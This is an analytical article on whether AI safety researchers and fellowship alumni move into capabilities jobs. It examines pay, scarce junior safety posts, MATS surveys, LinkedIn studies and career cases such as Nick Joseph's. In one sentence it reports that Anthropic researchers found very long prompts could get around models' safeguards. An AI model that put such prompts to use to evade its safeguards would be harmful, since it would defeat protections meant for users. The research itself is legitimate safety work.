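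Prominent researchers often don't explain their moves either. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026 and John Jumper left it for Anthropic, and neither had publicly given a reason when Fortune (2026) reported the moves. Contracts can also keep researchers from leaving. Google DeepMind reportedly had noncompete clauses that stopped some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months (Fortune, 2025), which could hold back someone who would otherwise have taken a better offer.

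Two researchers reportedly refused very large offers from Meta but later agreed to join, so their refusals are not clear evidence that money has limits. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description, and Tulloch joined the company in October. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke refused about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. Deitke's refusal shows only that the first offer was too low. Tulloch's reason for changing his mind is less clear, because the terms he accepted are not public.

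Refusals that make the news are also a biased sample. Reporters write about an offer because it is enormous, and a company whose employee turns one down has a reason to publicise it. A safety researcher offered another $60,000 to work on pretraining gets no coverage, whether they accept or decline. Nobody can calculate a refusal rate from a list of refusals without knowing how many people received offers. Tulloch and Deitke also weren't choosing between safety and capabilities work.

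### The shortage of junior safety jobs

Some people may take capabilities jobs because they couldn't find safety jobs. The best recent count of openings, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), covers every job on the public recruitment feeds of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of the 69 openings, only about four (6%) were classed as open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or that the job asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had an explicitly senior title.

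Most of the other advertisements gave no clear sign of seniority, so some of those jobs may have been open to beginners. Only 11 of the 69 stated a minimum level of experience, and the median was four years. The count includes both research posts and jobs such as chief of staff, but it excludes organisations without a public feed and jobs that employers fill through their contacts. Anthropic's job board, which the snapshot kept separate because most of its jobs aren't in safety, had almost the same share of early-career openings. A beginner who gives up on safety may therefore find junior capabilities jobs scarce at that lab too.

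The shortage seems to come more from a lack of supervisors than a lack of money. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hired people who could work almost independently from the start, even when they had funding for more staff. They also relied heavily on recommendations from people they trusted, which are hard for an outsider to get. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't get permission to hire them.

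MATS described the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also benefits if employers and donors think fellowships like its own are needed. Still, its account fits the job advertisements, and the two sources used different methods.

In a similar dispute about universities, policymakers often blame a shortage of AI lecturers on companies poaching them, but CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* found little evidence that departures to industry had distorted the academic job market. People can leave a field because it has no job for them, even without a higher offer from elsewhere.

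For a recent graduate who takes a capabilities job, the shortage of junior safety posts may matter more than the salary. That shortage can't explain why an established safety researcher would make the same move, because safety organisations want senior people. Pay, computing power or a change of interests is a more plausible reason.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Suppose each senior safety researcher can supervise three juniors. If a capabilities team hires one of these supervisors, the safety field loses that researcher and up to three junior places. The juniors who then take capabilities jobs may never have compared the salaries, but they are there partly because a supervisor took a better offer.

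### Has anyone measured the effect of pay?

Measuring the effect would require comparing two groups of similar safety researchers, one of which received higher-paying offers to do capabilities work for a reason unrelated to anything else that affects their choice. No published study has done this. The closest research is about scientists leaving universities for companies.

The largest study of pay, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, the inflation-adjusted earnings of the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. Moves from academia to industry sped up around 2017, and the earnings of researchers who moved permanently rose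 by 63% relative to those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

These figures are what one would expect if pay drew researchers out of universities. But companies also pulled ahead of universities in computing power and data over the same period, and the study doesn't separate the effect of pay from the effects of computing power and data.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) estimates the causal effect of publication, rather than pay, on moves to large technology companies. It covers about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. It compares authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers were rejected despite comparable ratings from referees. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by two to six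 percentage points over the next one to three years. Publication probably helps companies spot talent, so a safety paper could also bring its author offers from capabilities teams. The study did not look at safety researchers separately, and it doesn't show how many people would have moved for less money.

In *Matching or Clashing*, Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025) asked 469 scientists in the German state of Thuringia whether they wanted to leave academia for industry and whether a company had offered them a job. They then checked where the scientists worked three and a half years later. Scientists who had both wanted to leave and received an offer were the most likely to have moved to industry. Those who had an offer but didn't want to leave were the least likely to have moved, even less likely than those who had neither wanted to leave nor received an offer.

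This suggests that offers mostly move people who already want to go. But the result depends on a statistical correction for hidden traits, such as useful contacts, that could both bring someone offers and make them more likely to leave. Without the correction, the scientists with unwanted offers appeared the most likely to move to industry. This reversal makes the finding weak evidence. The study also did not compare larger offers with smaller ones.

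Even a firm estimate for universities might not apply inside a lab. A professor who joins a company may multiply their pay and gain far more computing power, while a safety researcher who moves to a capabilities team at the same lab keeps the same employer and perhaps the same shares. Labs could estimate the effect from their own records of salaries, transfers and refused offers, but they do not publish those records.

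## Where do people trained in safety research end up?

Some training fellowships follow up with their graduates, and their figures suggest that 75% to 80% work in safety and 1% to 11% work in capabilities. The capabilities range is wide because the 1% figure comes from a survey that more than half of the graduates didn't answer, and the 11% figure comes from a ratio that someone stated in an online comment without giving the underlying numbers.

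### The 2024 MATS survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, from 46% of those alumni. The survey asked what kind of work they were doing:

| Current work | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% | 21 |
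| Working or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |

The first two rows add up to the 78% in alignment work that MATS reported in its summary. That figure combines people who had jobs or internships with people doing research on their own, and the second group may be closer to leaving. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue.

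About a fifth of respondents were in neither alignment category, but not all of them had left safety work. Many alumni were pursuing academic careers or considering government and policy work, which can be safety work without being alignment research. Others were further from the field, such as a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

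MATS first reported a capabilities figure of 7%, or five people, but later revised it to one person out of 72. It removed two people who had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24 and so fell outside the report's scope. It removed two more because they first answered the survey in September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics.

In the comments on the report, MATS noted that including the two late replies would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. It argued that this would be misleading because it would leave out several other alumni who also replied late. The objection is fair, since adding only the late replies from people in capabilities inflates their share. But the figure is imprecise, since it can fall from 7% to 1.4% when four people drop out of the count.

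MATS also published how the three described their jobs. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, another worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at a start-up incubator. If jobs are classified by their main aim, the pretraining job is capabilities work, the incubator job looks more like safety or product work, and the combined job could be either capabilities or safety work. MATS did not identify which of the three appears in the statistics.

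Alumni on safety teams at frontier labs generally chose the alignment category, and some chose capabilities too. The alignment count could also be too high, because someone using RLHF to improve a chatbot could have ticked "alignment" even though the job may be product work.

### The 8:1 ratio

A 2026 comment citing MATS's long-term career data gave a much less favourable figure of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities jobs. The comment was on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS. Earlier in the comments, one reader had worried that training programmes supply people to capabilities teams, and another had replied with the results of the 2024 survey.

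Ryan Kidd almost certainly wrote the comment. The writer referred to "our alumni" and was updating their own view on a question on which the previous commenter had just cited Kidd.

A ratio of 8:1 means that 11% of the alumni who work in either safety or capabilities are in capabilities. If 80% of all alumni are in safety, then 10% are in capabilities and 10% do something else. A programme with 446 alumni would then have about 45 in capabilities. The 2024 survey implies a ratio of 56:1, or 35:1 without the independent researchers.

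The comment did not give the number of people in each group, the date of the data or a definition of a capabilities job. In 2024, MATS said it was separately researching where each of its alumni worked, mostly from public information, and would share the results. The ratio may come from that research. If so, it probably covers many people who never answered the survey, which would make it a better estimate than the survey's.

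Another reason to take the 8:1 ratio seriously is that MATS benefits from a high ratio, so one of its leaders had little to gain by volunteering a figure so much lower than the published one. Still, the ratio depends on whether MATS counted independent researchers as employed in safety and product engineers as employed in capabilities, which nobody outside MATS can check.

### How much could the missing replies matter?

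The survey and the ratio could differ because of response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. People who joined a pretraining team may not want to tell a safety programme, and those who never found a safety job may not want to reply, so the survey could overstate the share who stayed in safety.

Nobody knows what the missing alumni were doing, but it is possible to calculate how different they would have to be. If 72 replies are 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. Among those who did, 1.4% were in capabilities. Suppose the others were five times as likely to be:

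- 5 × 1.4% is about 7%, and 7% of 85 people is about six people.
- Adding the one respondent gives seven people.
- Seven out of 157 is about 4%.

If they were ten times as likely, the total would be about 13 people, or 8%. For the total to reach the 11% implied by the 8:1 ratio, they would have to be about 14 times as likely, and nearly one in five of them would have capabilities jobs.

The answer depends heavily on the starting point. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with the two late replies included:

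| Non-respondents' chance of being in capabilities, relative to respondents | True share, starting from 1 of 72 | True share, starting from 3 of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.4% | 4% |
| 5 times as high | 4% | 13% |
| 10 times as high | 8% | 23% |

If three respondents are counted as working in capabilities, non-respondents need only be a little over four times as likely to work there for the overall share to reach 11%. Three is too high, for the reason MATS gave and because the incubator job may not belong in the category. But one respondent is a very small number to base an estimate on, and the survey can't rule out a true share of 5% or 10%.

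The two figures may also both be right. About two years passed between the survey and the comment, and labs hired many people in that time. Some alumni who were in safety jobs or studying for a PhD in 2024 could have since moved to capabilities teams, and a larger share of later cohorts could have joined those teams than of the first four.

### Later figures from MATS

When it invited applications for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In another version of the invitation, MATS limited this figure to alumni who had graduated before 2025.

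Limiting the figure to people who graduated before 2025 makes it more useful. Around three-quarters of MATS fellows continue on a funded extension of six to 12 months, during which they do safety research whether or not anyone will hire them afterwards. Most of the pre-2025 graduates had finished the main programme at least a year before the invitation appeared. The 80% is therefore the closest available figure to a one-year retention rate, the share of a group still in safety work a year later. MATS did not explain in either version how it found out what people were doing.

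The newest figure is lower, at 75%. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, a web page that lists research from as late as August 2026, reports that share of alumni in "AI alignment, transparency, and security" and counts 631 participants since late 2021. The fall from 80% to 75% could mean that older alumni are leaving safety work, but it could also come from the larger number of recent graduates. The overall figure would be 75% if 80% of the first 446 participants were still in safety and about 63% of the 185 newer ones were too.

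That would be a normal rate for people who have only just finished. MATS reported that, of a group that took its extension after an earlier programme, 61% were working on safety full time within five months of leaving and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. By December 2024, 17% had not found a job. The percentages fit a group of about 18 people, so each person accounts for five or six percentage points.

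The same report is some evidence against the idea that capabilities teams readily hire anyone with safety training. Most of the group had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did. For these graduates, as for many others early in their careers, the difficulty was getting an offer. Labs have expanded since, and the experience of 18 people in 2024 may not be a good guide to 2026.

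MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, probably from around 30% of them. The results are hard to use. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the survey, has a table in which 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation and 50% to 100% worked at a frontier lab. In the most recent cohort, 17 of the 18 respondents were at a safety organisation and all 18 were at a frontier lab. Some overlap is possible if Anthropic counts as both, but this much looks like a coding error. In the survey's written summary, the share at safety organisations is 50% to more than 80%, which doesn't match the table.

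Its companion, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and recommends treating the survey as an upper bound. Even without the errors, the survey would reveal little about capabilities work, because it recorded the type of employer rather than the type of work, so an alignment researcher and a pretraining engineer at the same lab would be counted in the same category.

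### LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided the problem of missing replies by checking the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships. About a third (218) came from MATS, and 118 came from GovAI, which specialises in AI governance. Clay estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

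When a reader asked how many were at frontier labs, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. This is the only such published estimate covering several fellowships, but it only roughly indicates how many people do capabilities work. The 30 could include people in policy, security or recruitment, and safety researchers whose profiles don't mention their team, but they exclude anyone doing capabilities work at a start-up or a chip company.

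Job titles make it hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. One of the alumni in the 2024 MATS survey was about to become a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic to work on alignment. Labs also give that title to engineers who build products or train new models, so a profile that lists only the title doesn't show which kind of work the person does.

The 4.5% also depends on who is included in the total. Many of the 647 had trained in policy or journalism, so a pretraining team was unlikely to hire them. If all 30 had come from MATS, Apart and PIBBS, where most fellows do technical research, they would be about 10% of the 301 profiles from those programmes, close to the 11% implied by the 8:1 ratio. If the count of 30 is about right, the share among technical fellows is probably between 4.5% and 10%.

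Clay produced the results quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and called them directional. When another reader asked how the study defined working in AI safety, Clay replied that it had no formal definition. Clay also pointed out that MATS had reported a similar share for its own alumni, but this is weaker support than it seems because a third of the study's profiles belong to MATS alumni.

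Another reason the 80% is probably somewhat too high is that the profiles include people who were still on a fellowship, who were doing safety work by definition. If there were 100 of them, the share among people who had finished would be about 76%. Another 72 people (11%) had gone on to a second fellowship, including a fifth of those from ERA, a programme in Cambridge. They had stayed in safety, but some may have been moving between temporary positions because they couldn't find a permanent job.

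Finally, the study only covers people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, which for MATS was roughly half of all fellows. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because someone who has left for a capabilities team might remove a safety fellowship from their profile or keep it because it looks impressive.

Together, the three estimates of how many graduates work in safety for each one in capabilities look like this:

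| Source | In safety | In capabilities, or the nearest category | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 78% | 1.4% | 56:1 |
| Clay's LinkedIn profiles | About 80% | 4.5% at frontier labs, outside safety teams | 18:1 |
| Comment about MATS alumni, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 8:1 |

The voluntary survey has by far the highest ratio, possibly because people in capabilities jobs tend not to answer. But the three sources also cover different people at different times, so response bias may explain only part of the difference.

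### Anthropic Fellows, ARENA and SPAR

Anthropic hires many people who complete its fellowship. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full time on AI safety, and that it has supported many more in doing safety work elsewhere. In an older job advertisement, Anthropic said that over 40% had received a full-time offer. The two figures are compatible, since some people turn offers down and some offers may have been for work other than safety.

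Neither figure covers the majority who did not join. If 35 out of 100 fellows take safety jobs at Anthropic, anywhere from almost none to almost all of the other 65 could be doing safety work. The 35% is also based on people's first jobs at the company, so it would not change if some later moved to a capabilities team there.

Future figures from this programme will be harder to interpret. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a USC Viterbi careers notice for students, lists tracks in AI safety, reinforcement learning, and machine learning systems and performance, starting in January 2027. A fellow who trains in reinforcement learning and then joins a capabilities team has not left safety work. Unless Anthropic reports each track separately, outsiders won't be able to tell that fellow from one who trained in safety and then moved to capabilities.

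The latest rounds of ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, are too recent to have long-term results. ARENA taught 29 people in January and February 2026 and 26 in May and June. It judges itself by four aims, one of which is to speed up participants' move into AI safety careers. Participants enjoyed both rounds, giving them average ratings of 9.7 and 8.8 out of 10, but these ratings don't measure where participants will work later.

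Clay's study has the closest thing to career data for SPAR, a remote programme that pairs beginners with mentors. It found 13 people who had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, more than for any other programme on the technical side. Some SPAR participants evidently continue in safety research, but calculating a retention rate would require knowing how many people took part in SPAR and what the rest did next.

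### What online profiles can trace

Larger career studies use the same kind of information as Clay but collect it automatically. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records from the data company Revelio Labs. Each record has a job title, an employer, start and end dates and sometimes a description. The paper classifies a job as AI-related if its title or description contains any of 213 terms, then counts how many people moved from one company to another between 2010 and 2022.

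This works well for finding out which companies attract AI workers. The top tenth of companies by number of arrivals received 56% of the people who moved out of AI jobs in 2010 and 73% in 2022. In the United States, technology companies took in more AI workers from every other sector than general patterns of job-changing would predict. These are signs of strong competition for AI skills that a survey of a few hundred people could not have detected.

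The same method would miss almost every move from safety to capabilities work. The researchers included only companies listed on a stock exchange, and they treated all the subsidiaries of a parent company as one employer. Here is what they would have recorded for some imaginary moves:

| Move | What the study would record |
|---|---|
| From safety to pretraining, both at Google DeepMind | Nothing, because the employer is the same |
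| From safety at OpenAI to pretraining at Anthropic | Nothing, because neither company was listed |
| From testing models at METR to pretraining at Meta | Nothing, because METR is a nonprofit |
| From safety at Microsoft to pretraining at Meta | One AI worker moving from Microsoft to Meta |
| From pretraining at Microsoft to safety at Meta | One AI worker moving from Microsoft to Meta |

The last two moves have opposite effects on the number of people in safety work, but they look identical in the data. The study uses a list of terms to separate AI jobs from other jobs, and the list has categories such as generative AI, robotics and hardware, but none for safety. The study also classifies each move by the job the person left, so the new job may not involve AI at all.

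Another limitation is that Li and colleagues stopped at 2022, because records of later job changes are worse. Most MATS alumni had not yet started the programme by then, and ChatGPT had only just come out.

Some of these limits come from the researchers' choices, which suited a study of how companies' hiring relates to their market value. Someone studying safety careers could add private labs, nonprofits and government institutes, and look for changes of title within one employer. Vague titles and outdated profiles would be much harder to get around. Author lists on research papers could help, because someone named on several alignment papers is probably doing safety work. But capabilities teams publish less of what they do, so a researcher who stops publishing could have joined one, become a manager or left AI.

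### Mid-career researchers and changes over time

All the retention figures cover people who took part in a fellowship, most of them early in their careers. In the 2024 MATS survey, 40% of respondents had no degree above a bachelor's and only 20% had a PhD. Someone who learned safety research on the job at OpenAI in 2019, led a team and then moved to a capabilities group would not be in any of these datasets. Capabilities teams probably make their best offers to people with that kind of experience, so those people could move at quite a different rate from recent fellows.

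Surveys of people already in the field can't provide a retention rate, because they miss people who have left. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people, including staff at AI labs and safety organisations, about what had influenced their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so anyone who had left for good was unlikely to be included.

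The figures are also snapshots that mix people who finished a few months earlier with people who finished years before. This can hide a decline when a programme is growing, as in this invented example:

| Years since finishing | Alumni | Still in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| 2 | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| 1 | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| All | 350 | 295 (84%) |

The programme could truthfully say that 84% of its alumni are still in safety, even though it loses ten percentage points of each cohort every year. MATS has grown in roughly this way, from about 157 people in its first four programmes to 631 by 2026. MATS could settle the question by publishing the share of each cohort in safety work one, two and three years after finishing. Clay's dataset could provide the same breakdown for the other fellowships, and Clay lists this as a question collaborators might take up.

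### What they would have done otherwise

A retention rate does not measure how much difference a fellowship made, because some alumni would have ended up in the same kind of work without it. MATS chooses people who already want to work on safety, so a high retention rate partly reflects whom it admits. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests they were strongly committed before they arrived.

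The best available comparison would be between people who narrowly got a place and people who narrowly missed one, much like the earlier study of accepted and rejected conference papers. MATS has the records to do this. According to *MATS fellow selection*, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Those who never got a place from the list are probably similar in ability and interests to the weaker half of those who did, and MATS could look up both groups in two or three years.

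One year's applicants would not be enough. If 10% of the people with offers and 5% of those on the waiting list ended up in capabilities work, that would be 12 people compared with three, a difference that could easily arise by chance. MATS would need to combine several years of applicants. It would also need to find the people it turned down, who have even less reason than its alumni to answer a survey.

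## Is safety experience mainly a credential for capabilities jobs?

Safety experience helps people get jobs, but most graduates of training fellowships get jobs in safety. The least favourable ratio anyone has reported for MATS is eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities. If that ratio is right, only one in nine of these alumni could have used the fellowship to get a capabilities job. The strongest apparent support for the credential claim comes from individual careers. Nick Joseph, for example, went from OpenAI's safety team to leading pretraining at Anthropic.

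### Skill and credential

An employer may value safety research experience because the person learned useful skills, such as how to run large experiments on language models. Or the employer may treat it as evidence of ability the person already had, since a selective programme admitted them or a respected researcher vouches for them.

If a fellowship accepted one in 20 applicants and then shut down the day before it started, the fellows would have learned nothing, but employers would still know they had been selected. If labs hired them almost as readily as people who finished the programme in earlier years, the fellowship would be mainly a credential, whereas a loss of interest from labs would mean the training mattered.

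The two explanations lead to different expectations about hiring:

| | If safety experience teaches skills | If it proves existing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets hired | People who learned the most, even if they started with little experience | People from the most selective programmes, however much they learned |
| Which team hires them | Teams that use the same methods | Any team that trusts the programme or the referee |
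| How long they stay in safety work | As long as safety jobs make good use of the skills | Often only until they have the credential |

Neither explanation implies that people end up in capabilities work, because a safety team can want the skills or the proof as much as a pretraining team does.

Some safety researchers have skills that capabilities teams can use. In an interview recorded in May 2024 for 80,000 Hours, Joseph described a crisis before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, when his pretraining team had nobody free for a critical research project. He asked Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, for help, and Perez and most of his team worked on it for two weeks. They were useful almost immediately, even though they hadn't come from pretraining jobs.

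### What MATS alumni say they gained

In the 2025 MATS survey, which 123 alumni answered, they reported these benefits:

| Benefit | Mentions |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common single answer, with 32 mentions. The written summary in *Where do MATS alumni go?* puts connections and the résumé first and describes skill as less common than networking and credentials, but this is true only if the résumé, connections and references are combined into one category, which has 75 mentions. There are more mentions than respondents, so some people gave several answers, and the 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people. Connections are also not quite a credential, because a contact can tell someone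 about a job without vouching for them.

There are other reasons to treat the analysis with caution. It has no named author and belongs to *MATS fellow selection*, a set of analyses dated 10 May 2026 that MATS wanted for planning its next admissions round. Much of the set looks automatically generated. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, for example, includes a log of software errors, one of which had emptied several columns of data before the analysis began. The employment figures from the same survey also appear to contain a coding error, as described earlier.

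For the 2024 survey report, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them in job applications. Of those alumni, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had provided "legible career capital", meaning experience that an employer can easily recognise. Only 8% said MATS had not contributed. More alumni cited skills than the credential in both surveys, though the difference in 2025 was just two mentions. But alumni may not know why an employer chose them. For example, someone who learned a great deal may have got the job because the hiring manager knew their mentor.

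Participants in 2023 also gave MATS an average of 7.2 for technical skills, on a scale where 10 meant a significant improvement over what they would otherwise have done that summer. But one respondent to the 2024 survey, a former machine learning engineer, thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Ordinary engineering may be better training than a safety fellowship for someone whose real aim is a capabilities engineering job.

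MATS did not publish these answers separately for alumni in safety and capabilities jobs, so all 30 people who mentioned a stronger résumé may have used it to get safety jobs.

### Which employers value the credential

Ryan Kidd describes MATS as a source of credibility, though not of formal accreditation. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said fellows leave with a reference from a senior researcher, the prestige of having passed a demanding selection process, and a paper or other research that proves their ability. About 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree and about 15% have a PhD, so for many of them these may be the best evidence they can show an employer. But Kidd warned that the programme's name is often not enough for fellows who finish without a good piece of research.

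Admission to MATS may not be a good measure of how someone compares with other strong applicants. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS gave applicants for empirical research a score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills. Among 87 applicants, the correlation between this score and results on a work test designed by Anthropic was about 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. MATS had already removed most of the weaker applicants, which makes any relationship harder to detect, so the score may still separate strong applicants from weak ones.

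Hiring managers in the safety field rely more on having worked with a candidate, or on recommendations from people they trust, than on ordinary academic references. They told MATS Research that those references were of little use because professors praise all their students. Some wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research than a fellowship but let them assess four or five times as many people. These managers wanted information about candidates more than they wanted trained candidates. Others wanted better training, including practice on large shared codebases like those labs use.

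A reference from a MATS mentor is most useful to an employer who knows the mentor. A safety manager will often know the mentor's work, while a capabilities manager at another company may never have heard of them. The reference could help more in getting a capabilities job inside a lab such as Anthropic, where the mentor and the capabilities manager may be colleagues.

Having many kinds of safety experience doesn't seem to impress even safety researchers very much. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compared applicants whom at least one mentor had put on a list of preferred candidates with those no mentor had listed. If one person is picked at random from each group, the listed applicant has more kinds of previous safety experience about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. References from AI safety organisations were much more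 informative, and MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* describes them as the strongest signal of who would make a mentor's list.

Applicants' views on AI risk also mattered. MATS asked applicants to rank risks and scored how closely their order matched its own. Mentors listed 15% of applicants in the top fifth of scores, compared with 4% in the bottom fifth. This may keep out some people with little interest in safety, but an ambitious applicant could learn which answers MATS prefers.

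Capabilities teams look for different experience. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he was most excited to find strong engineers, and that 60% to 70% of his team were stronger in engineering than in research. He thought an experienced software engineer could learn the necessary machine learning very quickly. Anthropic had also hired a surprising number of theoretical physicists who had spent some months learning to program well. For engineers who make AI chips run efficiently, deep knowledge of hardware mattered more than experience with AI.

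Joseph advised applicants to find the job they wanted and do the closest thing to it in public. For pretraining, he suggested building tools to process a large public collection of web pages, then training models on the results. Most safety fellowships involve work much further from pretraining. Joseph was describing one team in 2024, but his account makes safety research look like an indirect way into capabilities work.

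Labs also seem reluctant to hire fellows for jobs that turn safety research into parts of a product. MATS Research found that labs mostly filled these jobs with their own engineers, who already knew their systems. The work required senior software skills that usually take years in industry to develop. If a fellowship is a weak credential even for the product work closest to safety research, it is probably a weak one for most capabilities jobs too.

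### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's fellowship works partly as a long job interview. In an older version of the job advertisement, Anthropic told applicants that doing well could show they were a good fit for a full-time job there. Fellows now spend four months on a research project with an Anthropic mentor. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship.

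The share who joined the company, over 35%, would be about 70 people if nearly all of the 200 had finished, and fewer if many were still taking part. Anthropic says they joined to work on AI safety but doesn't say which teams they went to. Some could be studying how models work internally, and others could be building safeguards for the released product. The figure should exclude any fellow who went straight into pretraining, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone did.

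For the people in that figure, the fellowship was a credential for safety work, as Anthropic intended. It announced the programme in 2024 to help talented engineers and researchers who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. Some may still see a safety job as a step towards something else. One alumnus in the 2024 MATS survey, who was about to join an alignment team at Anthropic, wanted to contribute to alignment but also listed engineering experience at a frontier lab, career capital and savings among their reasons.

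The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot for researchers from outside the company, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so it is too new to have results.

### From OpenAI's safety team to pretraining at Anthropic

The account Nick Joseph gave 80,000 Hours makes it less likely that his safety experience was mainly a credential for capabilities work, though his job history fits that explanation. He spent eight months on OpenAI's safety team, moved to Anthropic soon after its founding, and by May 2024 was managing more than 40 people who trained its language models.

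Joseph planned to become an economist and work on global poverty until people he met during an internship at GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, urged him to worry about AI. He took a few years to be convinced, then spent several years on computer vision at Vicarious, an AI company that had turned to robotics. When 80,000 Hours encouraged him to work on safety directly, he applied to OpenAI's safety team, which rejected him twice. Meanwhile, Vicarious let him spend half his time reading safety papers, and he wrote research summaries for an alignment newsletter. OpenAI hired him on his third attempt.

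At OpenAI, Joseph mostly worked on models that write code. He considered this safety research because a model that can write code might eventually help improve itself, and he wanted to understand how quickly such models would progress. When the leaders of the safety team left, most of them to start Anthropic, he followed because he shared their values. Anthropic had no code yet, and everyone was building the systems needed to train models. Joseph found he was best at making training more efficient. He later became manager of the pretraining team, which then had five people.

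Joseph applied to OpenAI's safety team three times, as someone who only wanted to get into OpenAI might have done. But that person would have had little reason to spend half of each working week on safety papers. Joseph also had years of machine learning experience before he joined, so he didn't need eight months of safety research to prove he could do the work. However, he was explaining his choices several years later, to an organisation that had influenced them, and he may have left out less flattering reasons.

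His time at OpenAI probably helped his career, through what he learned about training code models and the colleagues he followed to Anthropic. Some of those colleagues had worked on both safety and capabilities. Anthropic says that several of its founding team members developed scaling laws in 2019, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. A safety job at OpenAI in that period could therefore be unusually good preparation for pretraining. A fellowship project on detecting deception in a finished model would teach much less of what a pretraining team needs.

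Joseph's present job is now also close to the danger he once studied. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was joining Joseph's team to start a group that would use Claude to speed up pretraining research. In one of Karpathy's earlier projects, an AI system ran 700 experiments on training code by itself and found 20 improvements, which Karpathy said cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

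In the 2024 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Joseph about a criticism from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Mowshowitz opposed taking capabilities jobs at leading labs because faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems. He was also unconvinced by people who said they would learn skills there and use them for safety later.

Joseph largely agreed about learning skills. He thought the field was growing so fast that people could have more influence by contributing immediately. He estimated that only tens of people were working on large language models in 2021, compared with thousands by 2024. But he defended capabilities work for its direct effects. Anthropic's safety researchers had discovered that very long prompts could get around models' safeguards, and they could test this only because models able to read such prompts existed. He also doubted that other labs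 would slow down if Anthropic disappeared.

Wiblin replied that researchers still had plenty to learn from existing models. Joseph accepted this, but expected safety research to become better targeted as models came closer to human-level ability. They were arguing about whether Joseph's capabilities work does more good than harm, and neither suggested that he had joined the safety team to get a capabilities job.

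### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplace tasks for training and testing AI agents, with the long-term aim of automating all work. This is capabilities work, since the tasks are meant to help AI systems do more. The founders argued that full automation would bring enormous economic growth and much higher living standards. Critics, some of whom had seen Epoch AI's research as a contribution to AI safety, objected that it now appeared to be helping people build more powerful AI.

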